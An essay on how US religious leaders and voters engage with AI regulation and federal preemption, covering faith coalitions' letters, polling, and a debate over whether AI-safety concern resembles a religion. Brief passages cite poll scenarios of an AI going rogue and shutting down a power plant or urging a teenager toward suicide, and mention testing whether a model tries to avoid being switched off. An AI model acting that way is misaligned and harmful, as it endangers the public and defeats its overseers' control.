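In June 2025, the Logos & Sofia coalition (2025), a group of faith leaders who work on technology policy, wrote to congressional leaders against the moratorium. The National Association of Evangelicals joined them. Its *Faith Leaders Oppose Federal Moratorium on Artificial Intelligence* argues on religious grounds that God made people, not machines, in his image, so technology must serve human dignity. It also gives secular reasons, including that AI can cause unintended harm even when people use it for good purposes, and that both federal and state governments have a role in preventing abuse.

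In November, 43 faith leaders wrote to Congress about the defence bill. According to MacKenzie's *Over 40 faith leaders urge Congress not to include preemption*, they came from groups as different as the National Association of Evangelicals, the Jewish Earth Alliance and Liberty Counsel, a conservative Christian legal organisation. At least 19 of the 43 were rabbis, so "religious conservatives" describes only part of the coalition. Latter-day Saints took part through independent groups such as Mormon Women for Ethical Government, but their church did not sign.

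Non-conservative churches also opposed preemption. In June 2026, All Saints Episcopal Church's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave parishioners in Pasadena, California, a letter to send to their representative and senators.

The Catholic bishops spoke about AI in more general terms. Six committee chairmen of their national conference, the USCCB, sent Congress a letter of principles in June 2025. The conference's communications committee also supports legislation on data protection, accountability, bias and AI's effect on employment, according to the USCCB's *Positions on Artificial Intelligence*. After Pope Leo's encyclical, the USCCB published ten steps for keeping AI at the service of humanity, including protecting children and ensuring that humans are responsible for decisions. A Catholic could support all of this and still think that Congress rather than the states should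 regulate AI.

The Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the country, took an interest in AI early. Its policy arm, the Ethics & Religious Liberty Commission (ERLC), released the first faith-based statement on AI ethics in 2019, according to The Baptist Paper. In a letter, the ERLC (2023) asked Congress to develop AI policies that affirm the "God-given dignity and worth of human beings". Southern Baptist leaders produced another statement in 2026, but they intended it mainly for local churches.

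Some evangelicals wanted AI to develop quickly. In May 2025, a group including the pastors Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez and the head of the Assemblies of God wrote to Trump. Their letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Christianity in the Age of AI* (2025), says that America must win the AI race and that they want the AI revolution "accelerating responsibly". Their one large exception was "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control", which they opposed. To keep development responsible, they suggested an advisory council including people of faith.

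The letter's signatories told Trump that he leads the world "by Divine Providence to also guide AI". These pastors thought God had given the job of guiding AI to a president, who could do it well or badly, so their belief that God governs events did not lead them to leave AI to God. They also had a reason to flatter Trump, since they wanted something from him. TIME's *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate* notes that Rodriguez had spoken at Trump's first inauguration and that Moore had served on his evangelical executive board.

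It is hard to tell whether any of these letters influenced Congress. Church leaders alone would not produce a 99–1 vote, and state officials of both parties were lobbying for the same result. The leaders may also favor state AI laws more than their members do, just as the National Association of Evangelicals favored action on climate change more than its members did.

### The quotation test

The Institute for Family Studies has done more polling on preemption than any religious body. It has publicly campaigned against preemption, so it is not neutral. Michael Toscano, who leads its technology work, also signed the faith leaders' letter of November 2025.

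*The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of almost 6,200 registered voters. The survey included extra respondents from five Republican states (Florida, Kentucky, Louisiana, Tennessee and Utah) and from Michigan, where the parties are closely matched. Nationally, 36% of voters saw AI as a big threat, 35% found it concerning, 21% intriguing and 8% exciting.

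Respondents also read five quotations in random order, without learning who had said them.

| Speaker | Gist of the quotation | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | People who build AI should use moral discernment and design systems that reflect justice and reverence for life | 60% |
| Josh Hawley, Republican senator | AI is working against working people and putting a rich elite in power | 44% |
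| Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | AI will speed up science and greatly improve people's lives | 38% |
| David Sacks, White House adviser | America must cut red tape to help its AI companies win | 35% |
| Marc Andreessen, technology investor | AI may be the best thing civilisation has made, and developing it is a moral obligation | 32% |

The test measured only the appeal of the messages, because voters did not know who the speakers were. The institute's article on Utah nevertheless calls the Pope "by far the most popular spokesman" there. Hiding the names was a sensible way to keep people's opinions of the speakers out of the results. Leo's name might have increased support among Catholics or reduced it among people who dislike his politics. In the Italian experiment on a meat tax, the Pope's name made no difference.

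The messages also differ too much to be compared fairly. Hardly anyone is against moral discernment, so even someone who thinks AI will cure cancer could agree with Leo's sentence. Andreessen's quotation contains two bold claims, and a person who accepts only one of them may not agree with it. Even so, only 31% of voters disagreed, and more than a third took neither side.

Hawley's result is more informative than Leo's. Hawley's quotation is as extreme as Andreessen's in the opposite direction, but the share of voters who agreed with it was 12 points higher. More voters also agreed with it than with Altman's much milder promise of scientific progress. These voters were evidently more receptive to an attack on AI companies than to praise of AI. But none of the five quotations mentions God, so the test cannot show whether religious arguments about AI are persuasive.

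### Red states are not congregations

A November 2025 poll by the Institute for Family Studies and YouGov asked 1,000 voters whether Congress should add a provision to a military spending bill that would block states from regulating AI. The results were:

| | Oppose | Support | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| All voters | 57% | 19% | 24% |
| Trump voters | 43% | 25% | 32% |
| Harris voters | 70% | 14% | about 16% |

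The institute's summary mentions "majorities across parties", but fewer than half of Trump voters were opposed. The question may also have increased opposition, because it gave no argument for a single national standard and some people dislike putting unrelated measures in a military bill. These effects would have to be large to explain a three-to-one margin, however. An earlier poll by the institute, in June 2025, found about the same margin against the moratorium.

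In the larger survey, 62% of voters thought states should be free to regulate the use of AI in businesses and at home. In Utah, 63% of Republicans and 68% of Democrats supported states' right to regulate AI.

Toscano and Stone break down their results by party, state and education, but not by religion. The closest they come is asking parents what they worry about for their children. Passing on religious practice worried 26% of parents, while 38% worried about AI's effect on their children's job prospects. The survey therefore describes voters in conservative states and does not show what evangelicals or Latter-day Saints in particular think.

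Inferring Latter-day Saints' views from Utah's statewide total can produce a large error. Suppose that 60% of the state's voters are Latter-day Saints and that 65% of all its voters want states to be free to regulate AI. If every other voter wants this, they supply 40 of the 65 percentage points and Latter-day Saints supply the remaining 25, so support among Latter-day Saints is 25 ÷ 60, or about 42%. If all the opponents belong to other groups, support among Latter-day Saints is 100%. The actual figure could be anywhere between the two.

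Toscano and Stone also ran an experiment on voting. They told each respondent about one candidate, either a Republican or a Democrat, who took one of three positions:

- making AI companies liable for harm to children
- limiting state regulation of AI
- speeding up permits for power plants that supply AI data centres

Respondents said whether a candidate's position made them more or less likely to vote for that candidate. Both Trump and Harris voters preferred candidates who supported liability. Trump voters in Republican states were less likely to vote for Republican candidates who supported preemption, while those in Democratic states were more likely to do so.

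The researchers assigned the positions at random, so the experiment is good evidence that the positions affected what people said about a candidate. It is much weaker evidence about votes, since a real election involves dozens of issues and most voters choose their usual party. The results for smaller groups are also imprecise, because dividing 6,200 people among six combinations of party and position, three types of state and two types of voter leaves about 170 in each group on average. The balance between "more likely" and "less likely" in a group that small could easily be wrong by ten points.

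The institute nevertheless titled a summary of the results *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism*. Accelerationism is the view that AI should develop as fast as possible. The result on preemption partly supports that title. But the full report found, at most, extremely modest opposition in those states to candidates who would speed up power plant projects for data centres, which accelerationists also want. According to Smith, AI was rarely the main issue in the 2026 campaign, so few politicians can have won or lost because of it.

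### Protecting children or testing frontier models?

People can oppose federal preemption of state AI laws for very different reasons. A parent may want her state to stop chatbots from flirting with children, while an AI safety campaigner may want the state to make companies test whether a model can help build a bioweapon. Both need Congress to leave states free to regulate AI, but they may then disagree about which laws states should pass.

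Most religious statements on AI are closer to a parent's concerns than to concerns about frontier model safety. The faith leaders who wrote in November 2025 wanted protection for children, victims of fake sexual images, and workers whose employers use opaque algorithms. They did not ask for tests or audits of frontier models, and they said they did not want to halt progress.

The strongest conservative demand for testing came from Humans First, a conservative but not specifically religious group that wants technology to serve people without replacing them. In May 2026 more than 60 of Trump's allies, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, signed a letter it organised. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that they called for mandatory testing and government approval of dangerous frontier systems before release, citing bioweapons and attacks on infrastructure.

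In an April 2026 letter reported by Axios (2026), 20 religious leaders asked for a firm limit on AI, writing that the decision to take a life "must never be delegated to a machine". They also pointed out that the defence secretary could change the department's policy on autonomous weapons at any time without asking Congress.

| Who | Children, jobs and liability | Testing, audits and limits |
|---|---|---|
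| 43 faith leaders, November 2025 | Protection for children and workers, and against fake sexual images | No specific request |
| Catholic bishops | Protection for children, workers and personal data | Human responsibility for decisions, transparency and accountability |
| Evangelical letter to Trump, May 2025 | A warning about unemployment, but no specific law | No uncontrollable machines smarter than humans, and an advisory council |
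| 20 religious leaders, April 2026 | Not the subject of the letter | No machine should decide to kill |
| Humans First, May 2026 | Accountability for AI companies | Mandatory tests and government approval before release |

The coalition's focus on children gives its opponents an easy way to divide it. If Congress overrode state laws on frontier models but exempted child safety laws, many religious leaders would have what they asked for and could reasonably stop fighting. The White House offered an exemption of this kind with the executive order, but Utah's experience had given the institute a reason to distrust the offer.

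Liability could hold the two groups together. Toscano and Stone asked voters when AI companies should face major fines or penalties.

| What the AI did | Voters who wanted major penalties |
|---|---|
| Convinced a depressed teenager to commit suicide | 70% |
| Gave instructions to a terrorist | 70% |
| Went rogue and shut down a power plant | 69% |
| Caused a major error in a legal case | 58% |
| Gave a student incorrect study help | 43% |

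Voters were almost as willing to penalise a company for a rogue system as for the death of a child. Respondents were told to assume that the harm had happened, so their answers do not show that they think the two are equally likely. Liability can encourage companies to test their models, but it does not oblige them to. It also comes after the damage, when a company that had caused a catastrophe might be unable to pay or might no longer exist.

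A law can also serve both groups, as HB 286 tried to do by requiring plans to address child safety and harm to the public. The institute's article cites a Public Opinion Strategies poll in which 90% of respondents supported the bill. Nationally, *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports strong bipartisan support for government-designed tests of AI developers. The faith leaders may therefore have omitted requests for testing from their letters only because nobody had proposed the idea to them, or because they preferred to write about dangers they already understood.

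### Is fear of AI itself a religion?

As churches entered AI politics, Isaac Barnes May, a scholar of law and religion at Yale, argued that much of the AI safety movement itself resembled a church. *AI Regulation and the Risk of Ideological Capture*, published by Canopy Forum, discusses two overlapping communities, effective altruists and rationalists. Effective altruists try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers, and many work on AI risk. Rationalists discuss AI and human reasoning, often on the online forum LessWrong.

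May applies a test that an American judge proposed in 1979, in a case about Transcendental Meditation:

1. Does the belief system deal with ultimate questions? May says it does, because many members wonder whether the universe is a computer simulation and whether AI will end death or end humanity.
2. Is it comprehensive? He thinks so, and compares its influential books to a religious canon.
3. Does it have outward signs, such as rituals or clergy? He admits that this is the hardest part to satisfy, but points to the pledge many effective altruists make to give away 10% of their income, like a tithe.

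May worries that one community could dominate AI policy without the public noticing. Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close ties to effective altruism, paid some student organisers up to $80,000 a year. The *New York Times* introduced a podcast guest, who predicted human extinction, as an "AI researcher" without mentioning his links to the movement. May thinks politicians should treat people in the movement as they treat Quakers on war or Catholics on medical ethics, as contributors whose conclusions rest partly on a faith that others need not share. He also fears that attention to extinction distracts from present harms, such as unemployment and environmental damage.

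The main weakness of this argument is that a claim can be true whatever community it comes from. If a Quaker says a missile will miss its target, engineers should check the missile. Anyone can test whether a model gives useful instructions for making a weapon or tries to avoid being switched off, and the result does not depend on the tester's beliefs about the afterlife. Claims about what superintelligent machines will do in twenty years are much harder to check, so May's caution is more reasonable for those claims.

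His test is also so broad that a committed Marxist could pass it, with a theory of history, a canon of books and a May Day parade. Believing that the universe is simulated has nothing to do with thinking that a company should test its product. People can also worry about AI without joining any of these groups, as most worried Americans presumably do.

May draws on the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that laws need reasons that citizens of different faiths can share. That principle would apply to the churches' letters too. But Rawls later accepted that people may bring religious arguments into politics as long as they also offer public reasons in due course. The National Association of Evangelicals offered both when it wrote about God's image and about abuse and harm. An AI safety campaigner can offer a public reason by publishing the evidence that a model is dangerous.

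May says "AI believers" should be welcome in the debate but should not be the only people in it. He is right, and evangelicals, bishops and rabbis have helped to meet his objection by joining. Fear of AI should get neither more nor less weight for resembling a religion.

### When campaigners appeal to faith

Secular AI groups have started working with religious leaders. The Future of Life Institute hosts the evangelical letter to Trump on its website. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy group, publicised the faith leaders' letter on the defence bill.

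Suppose an atheist who campaigns for AI safety speaks at a Baptist church. She could say that Christians believe they answer to God for how they treat their neighbours, and ask whether a company that releases an untested machine is treating its neighbours well. She isn't pretending to share the premise, and her listeners know their faith well enough to correct her if she has misunderstood it. Rawls thought reasoning from other people's beliefs in this way was acceptable if it was sincere and not manipulative.

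An advocate for state AI laws would be using religious conservatives if she told them that AI was the beast in the Book of Revelation because she had read that many Americans think they are living in the end times. She would be frightening them with something she thought was false. It also might not work, since people who expect God to bring about the end of the world tend to be less supportive of drastic action against global risks.

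A false claim about religious authority would be just as bad. Kane and Perry's experiment on climate change used an invented article about what religious scholars agree on, and a campaign that published the same article would be lying to its audience.

Speakers who sincerely share their audience's faith can still owe their listeners some information. May describes lectures in which the technology investor Peter Thiel presented the desire to restrain AI as contrary to Christianity. Even if Thiel believes this, his listeners should know that he makes his living from technology companies. Church members should likewise know if an advocacy group drafted the letter their pastor is asking them to sign.

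Campaigners should also be honest about what a bill does. It would be wrong to ask a congregation to support a bill as a child protection measure if most of it is about frontier models. HB 286 would have been easy to describe honestly, because both of its purposes were in the text.

Finally, religious allies may want something different from what campaigners propose. A believer who objects to playing God, for example, may want a ban and care little about audits. A campaigner who respects her will report that view accurately, even if it is awkward in a meeting with legislators, and will not count her as a supporter of audits just because she signed a letter against preemption.
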